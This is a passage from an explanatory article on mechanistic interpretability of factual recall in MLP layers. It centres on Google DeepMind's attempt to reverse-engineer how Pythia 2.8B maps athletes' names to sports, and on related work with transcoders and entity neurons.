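# Memorised facts in MLP layers and the limits of sparse feature decomposition

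## What does it mean for an MLP layer to act as a lookup table?

A large language model can complete the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", even though nothing in the sentence indicates the answer. The fact has to come from the model's weights, the numbers that are set during training and stay the same across prompts. Since about 2020, researchers have traced much of this factual knowledge to one kind of component, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer. Some of them think the layer acts as a lookup table when recalling facts, taking in a name and returning attributes of the person with no intermediate steps that a human could interpret. This would be a problem for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what trained networks compute, because its main tools for MLP layers describe each layer's work as a small set of meaningful parts.

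### Tokens, the residual stream and the MLP layer

Text reaches a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. It starts out as the token's embedding (a fixed vector for each token in the vocabulary), and each layer reads it and adds something to it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one block of the model, at layer $l$ and position $t$, as two additions:

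$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}\left(x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)};\, x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,1:t)}\right)$$

$$x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\left(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\right)$$

The first line is the attention layer, whose heads $h$ bring in information from earlier positions. The second is the MLP layer, which has access only to the current position.

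An MLP layer at the token "Jordan" has no access to "Michael" until an attention layer has copied it over. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) found that models assemble whole words from sub-word tokens in this way, at the word's last token and mostly in the early and middle layers. Full names seem to work similarly. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied how a model recalls athletes' sports, they found that the input to the relevant MLP layers was the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname.

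In the notation of Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, and leaving out constant terms, an MLP layer computes

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d_m} f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Each $i$ is a neuron. It takes the dot product of the input $x$ with its input vector $k_i$, applies a nonlinearity $f$ such as ReLU (which turns negative numbers into zero), and adds its output vector $v_i$, scaled by the result, to the total. There are usually about four times as many neurons as dimensions in the residual stream; the model Geva and colleagues examined had 4,096 neurons per layer and 1,024 dimensions. At that ratio, MLP layers hold two-thirds of the parameters in a typical transformer's layers, and attention holds the rest. Most current models add a gate. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) writes the gated layer as $B((Ax)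 \odot \sigma(Gx))$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Each neuron then has two input vectors, one from $A$ and one from $G$, and its activation is the product of the two values computed from them, which scales a single output vector as before.

### Four names

Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball. Swapping their surnames gives two invented names, Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. In this example from Google DeepMind, neither token alone determines the sport. "Michael" is no evidence of basketball, and "Jordan" is only weak evidence. The sport depends on the pair, so a layer that only added up evidence from the two tokens could not separate the two players from the two invented names.

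The nonlinearity gets around this. Let `is_michael` and `is_jordan` be 1 when the token is present and 0 otherwise, and take a neuron that computes ReLU(`is_michael` + `is_jordan` − 1):

| Name | Sport | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | basketball | 1 | 1 |
| Tim Duncan | basketball | −1 | 0 |
| Michael Duncan | none | 0 | 0 |
| Tim Jordan | none | 0 | 0 |

A neuron that fires only when both "Michael" and "Jordan" are present computes a logical AND. If its output vector represents "plays basketball", the neuron acts as one entry in a lookup table, the entry for Michael Jordan. Tim Duncan needs a separate entry. A trained network doesn't have to use a whole neuron for each name, though, and it couldn't if there were more names than neurons.

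### Lookup tables and hashing

A lookup table lists each input with its output and has no rule that would give the output for an unlisted input. A telephone directory is a better example than a table of sums, because the rule for carrying digits can replace the table of sums and also covers sums that aren't in it.

MLP layers contain no literal list, so the definition needs a version that fits vectors, and Garcia and colleagues supply it. Take a set of key vectors $k_i$ (here, names), a set of value vectors $v_j$ (here, sports), and a fact set $f$ that assigns to each key the index of its value. A network $g$ stores the fact set if, for every key $i$ and every wrong value $j \neq f(i)$,

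$$\langle g(k_i), v_{f(i)} \rangle > \langle g(k_i), v_j \rangle$$

The output for "Michael Jordan" must line up better with "basketball" than with any other sport on the list. The network also produces an output for "Michael Duncan", as it does for every vector, but no fact constrains what that output is.

Any function with finitely many inputs can be written out as a table. Google DeepMind make this point about neurons, since listing a neuron's activation on every example describes it exactly. Calling a layer a lookup table is therefore informative only when there is no shorter description of what it computes.

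In ordinary software a lookup table is often a hash table, and discussions of MLP layers borrow the vocabulary, sometimes loosely. Google DeepMind distinguish a hash function from a hash table. A hash function turns any input into a code that looks random, so "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Smith" get nearly unrelated codes even though they share a first name. A hash table applies a hash function and then uses the code to fetch stored data. The facts are all in the stored data, and the hash function doesn't depend on them, so it scrambles "Michael Duncan" just as well as "Michael Jordan". Hashing would be useful in an MLP because it removes the misleading resemblance between people who share a name, and the team used its set of athletes to test whether early layers hash and later ones look up.

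### Why researchers look for facts in MLP layers

Geva and colleagues pointed out that the formula for the layer is almost identical to that of a key-value memory, an older design that compares a query with a set of keys and returns a blend of the matching values. On this view, each $k_i$ is a key that detects a pattern in the text, and each $v_i$ is a value that favours certain next tokens. They sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model, retrieved the 25 text openings that activated each one most, and had graduate students look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. One neuron, for instance, responded to text ending in a range of times. But "key-value memory" should not suggest one fact per neuron, because many texts share these patterns and the layer's output usually combined the contributions of many neurons. A typical input activated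 between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual neuron.

The stronger evidence about facts came from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They ran GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then ran it again with noise added to the subject's embeddings, which usually made the model lose the right answer. In a third run they kept the noise but restored single internal states to their clean values to see which brought back "Seattle". Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring the MLP contributions recovered up to 6.6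 points, and restoring attention only 1.6. They then changed individual facts by slightly editing one MLP weight matrix, for example making the model associate the Space Needle with Paris. Their method treats the matrix as a linear memory that stores many key-value pairs across all its entries, whereas Geva and colleagues interpret the layer neuron by neuron.

A successful edit to a layer does not show that the fact was stored there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. How strongly the restoration test pointed to a layer had almost no relation to how well an edit worked there; at layer 6, the usual place to edit, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised that to 94.8%. Many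 facts also appeared to be stored outside the layers that the editing methods change. The tracing evidence that MLP layers play a role in recall still stands, but the edits add little to it, and claims that a given fact is stored in a given layer deserve some suspicion.

### Features and superposition

If single neurons are the wrong unit for interpretability, the usual alternative is the feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tried several definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* and were not fully happy with any. Their working definition of a feature is a property of the input to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They assume that networks represent features as directions, such as the gender direction in word embeddings. If two features with directions $W_1$ and $W_2$ are present with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, the vector representing them is $x_1 W_1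 + x_2 W_2$.

Neurons seldom match features one to one, at least in language models. Many respond to several unrelated things, and superposition is the leading explanation. A space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. A network can therefore represent far more features than it has dimensions or neurons, but with some interference, since each active feature also registers faintly as many others. This tradeoff is worthwhile when features are rare, because rare features are seldom active at the same time. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this with a tiny network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged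 as a pentagon.

Those networks were small and trained on artificial data, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much carries over to real models. Still, facts clearly fit the pattern, because a model has reason to store a huge number of them and hardly any are relevant at a given token.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo superposition. It is a separate, wide network that takes a vector of activations $x$ from the model and rebuilds it out of a few pieces:

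$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The entries of $z$ are its latents. Each latent has an encoder direction, a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which it contributes to the output. There are many more latents than dimensions, but training penalises activity, so only a few are active on any one token. The average number of active latents per token is called the L0. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to one feature.

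A transcoder has the same equations and a different target. It receives the *input* of an MLP layer and has to predict that layer's *output*. Dunefsky and colleagues train it on the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z(x)\|_1$$

where $\text{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's output. The first term asks for an accurate reconstruction. The second adds up the activations of all latents, and a larger $\lambda$ buys fewer active latents at the cost of accuracy. One latent they found, in the first MLP layer of the small model GPT-2, responded most to tokens such as "kowski", "owsky" and "zyk", and so seemed to detect Polish surnames.

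The change of target matters because an SAE describes the contents of a vector at one point in the model, but not how a layer got from its input to its output. Suppose a latent for Polish surnames before an MLP layer appears to drive another latent after it. An experiment on one prompt can confirm the link for that prompt, but it can't establish whether English surnames would have had the same effect, because the connection runs through many neurons and its strength changes with the input. With two transcoders, the direct contribution of an earlier latent to a later one is the earlier latent's activation times the dot product of its decoder direction with the later latent's encoder direction. That dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every prompt.

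Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic extended the design in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). In their cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a latent reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, which shortens the chains of latents to follow. They use the CLT to build an attribution graph for a single prompt. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents and the candidate outputs, and each edge measures how much one node added to another. They hold the attention patterns fixed, so the graph leaves out why the model attended where it did. On the order of a hundred latents are active per token, and the largest CLT, built for Claude 3.5 Haiku, has 30 million latents.

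### What the dictionary leaves out

No transcoder matches its layer exactly. The error term is what remains:

$$e(x) = \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)$$

Sparse dictionaries can miss a large part of a layer's output. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) tested published dictionaries on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The SAE accounted for 70% of the variance in its target and the transcoder for 64%. Errors also compound across layers. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with their best CLT, the most likely next token matched the original model's on about half of a set of moderately hard prompts.

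For attribution graphs they therefore add the error $e(x)$ back at each layer, as a constant fixed for the prompt in question. The graph then reproduces the model's output exactly, and the constants appear in it as error nodes. An error node has outgoing edges, because later latents read it like anything else in the residual stream, but it has no incoming edges. A latent's encoder direction can be used to work out which earlier nodes made it active, whereas the error is the result of a subtraction and has no encoder. The original layer did compute the error from its input, but through the dense neurons that the transcoder was supposed to replace. When Ameisen and colleagues scrambled the spelling of a request for malicious code, nearly every node on the request's tokens was an error node, so they could not trace where the model's refusal came from. A fact could disappear in the same way.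 If the step from "Michael Jordan" to "basketball" fell into the error term at the token "Jordan", the graph would show "basketball" coming from an error node, and it could not be traced back any further.

Even a small error would not show that a CLT computes what the original layer does. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a CLT could reproduce the training data perfectly and still have learned a different function, whose outputs differ from the layer's on unfamiliar inputs. They use the term mechanistic faithfulness for the degree to which a replacement works in the same way as the original layer.

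All these tools assume that a layer's work on any given input splits into a few parts that mean something on their own. Elhage and colleagues call the underlying property decomposability and offer it as a hypothesis about networks in general. The assumption looks safe for Polish surnames, since many inputs share the property and one latent can serve them all, but the entry for Michael Jordan applies only to him. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes such a fact as a link between two features, one for the man and one for basketball players. If that is right, a sparse dictionary has two features to find, but the link between them is harder to account for. Google DeepMind argue that a lookup table has no internal structure to interpret, so if an MLP layer produces its links by lookup, it is unclear what a dictionary could correctly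 show about them. It might use a latent for each famous name, build the answer from latents that have no counterpart in the original layer, or leave the fact in the error term.

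## What did the attempt to reverse-engineer athlete facts find?

The Michael Jordan example comes from *Fact Finding*, a series of five Google DeepMind posts in which Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain, neuron by neuron, how one of these lookup tables in a language model maps athletes' names to sports. They isolated a small stack of layers that performs the lookup and showed that two simple accounts of how it works are wrong, at least in their strong forms. They never found the right account, and they consider the ambitious version of the project mostly a failure.

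The team used Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters and 32 layers, because it was the smallest one that could do the task for many athletes. Each prompt gave the example that Tiger Woods plays golf, followed by an unfinished sentence such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for the model to complete. From a larger Wikidata list, the team kept about 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model assigned more than 50% probability to the correct sport. They chose this threshold to limit lucky guesses, since a model choosing at random among three sports is right a third of the time, but the filter still lets some through.

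### Cutting the model down to five MLP layers

Google DeepMind worked backwards from the model's answer. For each attention head and MLP layer, they substituted its output from a prompt about an athlete who plays a different sport, changing only the direct path to the model's final output, and measured how much the correct sport's score fell relative to the other sport's. Few components had much effect, and the six most influential attention heads mostly attended from the end of the prompt to the last token of the athlete's name, so the sport had to be in the residual stream at that token already.

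The strongest of these heads was L16H20 (head 20 in layer 16, counting from 0), and the other five got much of their effect from its output. A head copies a linear function of the vector at a position, so the team could combine L16H20's weights with the model's output vectors for "baseball", "basketball" and "football" to get a linear classifier that reads a sport off the residual stream. Unlike the usual probe, which researchers train on a model's activations, this classifier needs no training data and shows directly how the model could use the information.

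The classifier was already about 90% accurate when applied at layer 6, and it improved little after layer 8. The lookup was therefore mostly finished well before layer 16. The team removed parts of the model to see which ones the lookup needed, usually by mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average over many prompts. Removing the text before the name made little difference, and the same was true of removing all attention layers from layer 2 onwards, but removing attention layer 0 or 1 ruined the result.

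| Version of the circuit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full model, on the filtered athletes | 100% |
| Linear classifier in place of everything from layer 16 | 98% |
| Name only, no attention from layer 2, MLP layers up to 15 | 94% |
| The same, stopping after MLP 6 | 85% |
| The same, without MLP 1 | 81% |
| Two-token names only, with fixed attention weights as well | 86% |

The last figure isn't comparable with the others, because it leaves out athletes with longer names. For two-token names the input became very simple. Pythia's attention and MLP layers read the same vector in parallel, unlike in the equations given earlier, so MLP 0 receives only the current token's embedding and amounts to a second embedding table. Once the attention weights are fixed, the vector that enters MLP 2 is a plain sum:

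$$x = e_{\text{first}}(\text{Michael}) + e_{\text{last}}(\text{Jordan}) + b$$

Here $b$ is a constant, and $e_{\text{first}}$ and $e_{\text{last}}$ are separate tables of vectors, so "Duncan" has a different vector as a first name than as a surname. The sum passes through MLPs 2 to 6, which have about 50,000 neurons in total, and the linear classifier can read the sport from the result. The team called this the effective model. It comes from a trained language model, but it is small enough to study as a single function from name to sport.

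The team made the cut after layer 6 partly for convenience. Accuracy rose fairly steadily as they added layers, and they could have stopped almost anywhere between layers 4 and 15. They chose a point just after the gains started to shrink, and think the later MLP layers mostly strengthen the representation of a sport that the earlier ones have looked up.

Because the text before the name mattered so little, Google DeepMind tested whether early layers in general process only nearby tokens. The team compared the residual stream at a token given its full context with that at the same token given only the last few tokens. The two were much more alike in early layers than in later ones, and the difference grew gradually up to about layer 10. But they were never identical, even at layer 0, and early layers used quite a lot of distant context on punctuation and common words such as "of". On fragments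 of words and names, the match was extremely close. Treating the athlete lookup as a function of the name alone is therefore a good approximation, but it isn't true in general that early layers process only local text.

### Single-step detokenization, and hash-and-lookup

The effective model has to compute something like an AND of first name and surname. Google DeepMind proposed two mechanisms and deliberately stated both in strong forms so that experiments could disprove them.

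Single-step detokenization is the more direct hypothesis. Detokenization means turning raw tokens into a representation of what they name. Under this hypothesis, many neurons each compute an AND on the name's tokens and write out every fact the model has about that person. Each neuron fires for many athletes, and each athlete has a different set of neurons. For example, one neuron might fire for (Michael or Tim) and (Jordan or Duncan). It would also fire for the invented name Tim Jordan, and for Michael Jordan it would write out facts about Tim Duncan as well. These errors differ from neuron to neuron, but all of Michael Jordan's neurons write out "basketball", so the right answer adds up and the noise mostly cancels.

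If this were true, one MLP layer could be enough. The five layers would work in parallel, without using one another's outputs. The same neurons would matter for every fact about a given athlete, and the neurons that write out the sport would themselves compute the AND.

Hash-and-lookup works like a hash table spread over two stages. The first few MLP layers turn the summed name into a code nearly perpendicular to every other name's, and later layers map the codes to sports. To see exactly how shared names would cause trouble without the first stage, suppose a "basketball neuron" reads the summed names directly and fires when the dot product with its input vector $w$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$. Write $m$ and $t$ for the first-name vectors of Michael and Tim, and $j$ and $d$ for the surname vectors of Jordan and Duncan. Then

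$$w \cdot (m + j) + w \cdot (t + d) = w \cdot (m + d) + w \cdot (t + j)$$

If the neuron fires for both real players, the left side is greater than $2\theta$. The right side must be too, so the neuron also fires for at least one of Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. Scrambling the names first removes this constraint, so a single neuron can fire for basketball players without firing for their recombined names.

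Under pure hashing, the hashing layers should process famous and invented names the same way. An athlete's sport should be no easier to read after those layers than before them, then suddenly become easier to read once lookup begins. The neurons that look up Jordan's sport could also differ from those that look up his team. The researchers never expected this strong version to hold exactly, because even if a network began with purely random scrambling, further training would probably adapt the hashing layers to the names that matter.

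### Testing single-step detokenization

In the first test, the team cut the connections between pairs of MLP layers while leaving each layer's connection to the later attention heads intact. If the layers work in parallel, this should not reduce performance. But performance fell significantly, especially when the team cut paths starting from MLP 2, so later layers evidently depend on what MLP 2 adds. The team pointed out that this dependence could still be trivial. For example, if MLP 2 always doubled the surname vector, later layers would have adapted to the doubled version, and cutting the path would reduce performance even though MLP 2 had computed nothing of interest.

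The test of shared neurons used Michael Jordan alone, because facts about many athletes at once were hard to collect. Google DeepMind found nine facts that the model could complete about Jordan:

- his sport, his league and his shirt number
- his college, in North Carolina
- the year the NBA drafted him (1984) and the year of an Olympics he played in (1992)
- the Chicago Bulls, the Charlotte Hornets (as majority owner) and the film *Space Jam*

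They then replaced each neuron in MLPs 2 to 6 with its average value, one at a time, and recorded the change in the log probability of each right answer. If the same neurons serve every fact, a neuron that matters for the Bulls should matter about as much for North Carolina. The correlations between facts were very low, except for a moderate one between 1984 and 1992, perhaps because both answers are years. The test covered only one man, and other neurons may compensate when one is missing, which would make the measurement less reliable. Still, the strong form of single-step detokenization predicts high correlations, and it is hard to see how compensation alone would make them so low.

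The most elaborate test asked where the AND gets computed. Let $A$ stand for "the first name is Michael" and $B$ for "the surname is Jordan", and let $E$ be a neuron's average activation over all names that fit a description. The non-linear excess is

$$E(A \wedge B) - E(\neg A \wedge B) - E(A \wedge \neg B) + E(\neg A \wedge \neg B)$$

It takes the value for Michael Jordan, subtracts the values for other Michaels and other Jordans, and adds the value for everyone else. For the ReLU neuron in the table of four names, the result before the ReLU is $1 - 0 - 0 + (-1) = 0$, because the neuron has only added up its inputs. After the ReLU it is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$, which indicates an AND. An OR would give $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$.

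A neuron can also have a positive excess because it passes on an AND that an earlier layer computed. In that case the excess is already there before the neuron's own nonlinearity, which in Pythia is the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. Google DeepMind therefore measured how much the excess grew across each neuron's GELU, for every combination of about 100 first names and 100 surnames. They kept the neurons where it grew, counted any negative excess before the GELU as zero, and multiplied each neuron's growth by its direct effect on head L16H20. The sum is the part of the AND that neurons compute themselves and send directly to the sport classifier. If detokenization happens in a single step, this part should account for nearly all of the total, but its median share was about 23%.

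So most of the AND seems to reach the classifier through neurons that build on earlier ANDs. The team considered this strong evidence against the hypothesis, but warned against relying too heavily on the measurement, because it takes differences of differences and involves many judgement calls. One such call was to treat negative excess as zero, which may hide some ANDs, since a GELU also has a small negative range that a network could use. The ratio stayed far from 1 when they tried to allow for this. Together with the path cuts and the nine facts, this result makes a convincing case that the five layers work in several steps.

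### Testing for hashing

To test whether the early layers were hashing the names, the team trained a new probe after each layer to read the athlete's sport from the residual stream, using 80% of the names for training and the rest for testing. The summed name vectors alone already gave about 50% accuracy, against 33% for guessing, probably because some tokens occur in only one athlete's name. Accuracy then rose fairly smoothly through the layers that were supposed to be hashing. Pure hashing would have produced no improvement there, so this result rules it out. However, accuracy jumped markedly between layers 4 and 5, which may mean that layer 5 does more of the lookup.

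The MLP layers also added longer vectors for known names than for unknown ones. The team tested this by combining all the single-token first names and surnames from its athletes and comparing the real people with the invented ones. The difference appeared even at MLP 1, which isn't needed for finding the sport. Pure hashing predicts no such difference, but this is weaker evidence than the probes, because a network could hash common names more efficiently than others.

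The third test turned out better for the hypothesis. For a linear layer, the outputs for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would add up to the same vector as the outputs for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. If $P$ and $Q$ are two known names, $P'$ and $Q'$ are the same names with surnames swapped, and $R$ and $S$ are arbitrary unknown names, the team's measure of broken linearity comes to

$$\frac{\|\text{MLP}(P) + \text{MLP}(Q) - \text{MLP}(P') - \text{MLP}(Q')\|}{\|\text{MLP}(P) + \text{MLP}(Q) - \text{MLP}(R) - \text{MLP}(S)\|}$$

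A value of 0% means the layer only adds up the parts of the name, and 100% means the swapped names are no closer to the originals than random names are. Most of the MLP layers scored 60% to 70%, with MLP 2 slightly lower. In the residual stream, which also carries the original sum forward, the figure rose from about 30% after layer 2 to 50% after layer 6.

Any MLP layer would do some of this because it is nonlinear. To find out how much, the team randomly shuffled the weights and biases and reran the test. The shuffled layers reached only 20% to 40%, so trained layers separate names that share parts more than an arbitrary MLP would. This also held for pairs of unknown names, as one would expect of hashing. These results don't establish that hashing is the only or even the main thing these layers do, and the probes indicate that the layers are already computing the sport at the same time.

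### The baseball neuron

Most of the 50,000 neurons had diffuse effects, but Google DeepMind found one that looked like part of a lookup stage. This neuron, L5N6045, tended to be more active on baseball players than on other athletes. Its ROC AUC was 89.3%, meaning that a random baseball player would activate it more than a random other athlete 89.3% of the time (chance would be 50%). Its output also raised the score for baseball through head L16H20. Setting the neuron to its average value increased the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, and setting it to zero increased it to 0.559.

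These are large effects for one neuron, but the model kept most of the knowledge without it. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer, so the rise under mean ablation means a typical probability fell from roughly 85% to 75%. The model therefore has other ways of linking baseball players to "baseball".

The neuron partly strengthens an existing signal. Its input and output weights have a cosine similarity of 0.456, so it writes partly along the direction it reads. When the team removed that direction from its input, along with two others that favour baseball, its ROC AUC fell only from 88.7% to 83%, so it must also pick up information about baseball players that isn't yet a baseball signal. It isn't purely a baseball neuron. On news text it usually responded in baseball-like contexts and sometimes to other sports such as cricket, but on Wikipedia it also responded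 to "External" in the heading "External Links".

In a further experiment, the team removed from each athlete's residual stream vector everything that lay in the space spanned by the vectors of the roughly 1,500 other athletes, about 60% of the model's 2,560 dimensions. On what remained, the neuron still distinguished baseball players from others with an ROC AUC of about 60%. At first, this seemed to show that the neuron looks up individuals using something unique to each player, since the removal was expected to eliminate anything baseball players had in common.

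The team later realised that this doesn't follow. Suppose every baseball player's vector is a shared "baseball" direction plus a lot of random noise. The space spanned by 1,500 such vectors may not fully contain the shared direction, so the neuron can still respond to the part that remains after the removal. The result fits both a neuron that looks up individual names and one that strengthens a baseball signal from earlier layers.

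### What survived

Single-step detokenization and pure hashing are both false for this circuit. Under the weaker hypothesis that remains, the early layers mostly separate names from one another but also carry some information about the sport, which later layers reinforce. The evidence broadly fits this hypothesis, but it would also fit almost any gradual process that breaks linear structure, and the team found the hypothesis extremely hard to falsify. Many other mechanisms could also fit the data, because the team had only about 1,500 facts to constrain the behaviour of 50,000 neurons.

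Nanda and colleagues were more confident about what the lookup produces than about how it works. By the end of the early layers, the last token of an athlete's name carries what they call a multi-token embedding, a vector from which linear projections recover the athlete's attributes. They suggested treating the early MLPs as a black box that produces this embedding, and argued that looking up memorised facts may involve no readable intermediate steps. In a later review of the project, Nanda called the results fairly negative and recommended other approaches, such as transcoders.

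These findings come from one model and one kind of fact. The detailed tests covered only two-token names and three possible answers, and the team expected that questions needing several facts in a row might work differently.

### Later work on other models

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) repeated part of the study on the same athletes in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They trained probes for the sport in three newer models, and accuracy rose steeply over layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. The early, gradual lookup is therefore not unique to Pythia. Pythia's clean split, with attention first and MLPs afterwards, may not hold in other models, because they also found attention heads after layer 2 that affected how the sport was represented. However, these heads may only have been gathering the tokens of the name.

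Guo and colleagues also tried to make models forget that basketball players play basketball, by training only selected components. After they trained the early lookup MLPs, the model picked the right sport in 11% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 20% when they trained the whole model and 85% when they chose components by the restoration test that Meng and colleagues used. This result is better evidence that the early MLPs store the facts than an ordinary successful edit would be, because the question format differed from the one in training. However, the gap between 11% and 20% is modest, and it doesn't show how the layers store the facts.

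*Too Late to Recall* (2025) studies models that handle both text and images. In all the language models tested, the attribution method picked out early MLP and attention layers at the tokens naming the entity, and middle-to-late layers at the end of the prompt. This matches the broad layout in Pythia, and early attention again contributes.

Other researchers have looked for neurons tied to the relation being asked about instead of the person. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied 12 relations, such as a company's chief executive or a person's sport, in the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2. They ranked neurons by how well their activity distinguished prompts about one relation from prompts about the others, and took the top 3,000 for each. Most were in the middle layers. For most relations, switching off these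 neurons lowered accuracy on facts about entities not used to select them, while switching off 3,000 random neurons made little difference.

In that study, "neuron" has a broader meaning and covers every output of each of the three weight matrices in an MLP layer, which gives 835,584 neurons in the smaller model. Even so, the effects were spread across many neurons. Switching off 50 neurons cut accuracy on which constellation a star belongs to from 80% to 50%, but accuracy on people's occupations was still around 20% after 50,000 were switched off. Liu and colleagues also tested 103 answers that the smaller model still got right without the top 1,000 neurons but got wrong without the top 3,000. Removing only the additional 2,000 made 25 of these answers wrong, so most of them failed only when both groups were removed. The sets of neurons for different relations also overlapped. "Mother" and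 "father" shared 2,053 neurons, and removing the neurons for one relation sometimes improved answers about another.

These neurons are unlikely to be the lookup table for athletes. They generalise across entities, and most are in later layers than the ones where Pythia retrieves the sport. Pythia retrieves it even when the prompt is only a name, so these neurons probably have more to do with selecting the requested attribute. *ACE* (2025) describes a related separation of roles for questions that chain several facts. In GPT-J and Qwen3-8B, "query" neurons activate "value" neurons with interpretable content, so chained recall may have interpretable steps even if the lookup of a single name has none.

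The main challenge to the picture from Pythia comes from Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. They searched seven models for "entity cells", single MLP neurons tied to one person, place or other entity. For each of 200 popular entities they used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and measured every neuron at the last token of the name. If $z$ is a neuron's activation in standard deviations from its average on generic text, they ranked neurons by

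$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

which favours neurons that respond strongly and consistently whatever the prompt asks about the entity. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5 for 99% of the entities. The same neuron usually came top for misspellings of "Barack Obama", and one neuron came top for Paris in several languages.

Yona and colleagues then intervened on these neurons. Multiplying the activation of Obama's neuron by −3 reduced a normalised score for recall about him from 1.0 to 0.123, but left the score for Trump at 0.996. By their criteria, 131 of the 200 neurons had an effect specific to their entity. They also replaced names with the letter X, gave the X an average entity vector, and switched on the original entity's neuron. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the real name, this put the right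 answer among its top five next tokens 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they switched on a different entity's neuron.

This differs greatly from the diffuse lookup in Pythia, where no neuron seemed to matter for all of Jordan's facts. If a single early neuron indicates "this is Obama" and later layers retrieve the attributes, then the lookup has at least one intermediate step that a person could interpret. But the interventions are quite forceful. A factor of −3 reverses a neuron's usual output and triples its size, which is a stronger change than silencing the neuron. In the X experiment, the activation strength was tuned separately for each entity, which probably makes the result look stronger than it is. The effects were also much less consistent in other model families.

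Some of the neurons may respond to a token more than to an entity. Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share a top neuron, as do Troy and Helen of Troy, and the names in each pair end in the same word. Names made of common parts are a harder test and closer to the athlete problem. The neurons for Michael Jackson, Will Smith and Billy Joel passed this test, but those for George Washington, James Madison and Muhammad Ali did not.

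The first six layers of Qwen2.5-7B have roughly 114,000 neurons, and the model has probably learned facts about far more people and places than that, so each entity can't have its own neuron. Very famous entities may have dedicated neurons while the rest share. That would fit both sets of results, since most of the 1,500 athletes are much less famous than Obama or Paris, but it doesn't explain why Michael Jordan's nine facts had so little in common at the level of neurons. Pythia was not among the seven models, so the results may differ just because the two models store facts differently.

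## Does pure memorisation leave anything to interpret?

After failing to explain the athlete lookup, the Google DeepMind team asked whether it contained anything to interpret. In the fourth post of the series, they argue that a network which only memorises has no meaningful intermediate steps, so better tools would not have found any. The argument is mostly conceptual, and they regard it as less rigorous than the rest of the series.

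### The argument

A task is pure memorisation if the examples a learner has seen don't help with new ones, except by showing how common each answer is. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers doesn't tell you which team Donovan Mitchell plays for. The researchers illustrate this with two sets of blue and red points. In one, they chose each point's position and colour at random, so a learner has to memorise every point. In the other, the points form nine clusters in a checkerboard pattern, and a learner that finds the clusters can predict the colour of a new point.

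Google DeepMind describe the difference in terms of microfeatures and macrofeatures. A microfeature picks out one example or a small group of closely related ones, such as `is_Michael_Jordan`. A macrofeature is a property that many examples share and that could support generalisation, such as belonging to a cluster. Macrofeatures can still be irrelevant to the task. For example, many athletes have the first name George, but knowing this barely helps to predict their sport.

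"Plays basketball" is an awkward case, because many athletes share it and it settles the answer. The team set it aside on the grounds that the model doesn't have this feature until the lookup is finished. Their argument covers only the features available beforehand, and it goes like this:

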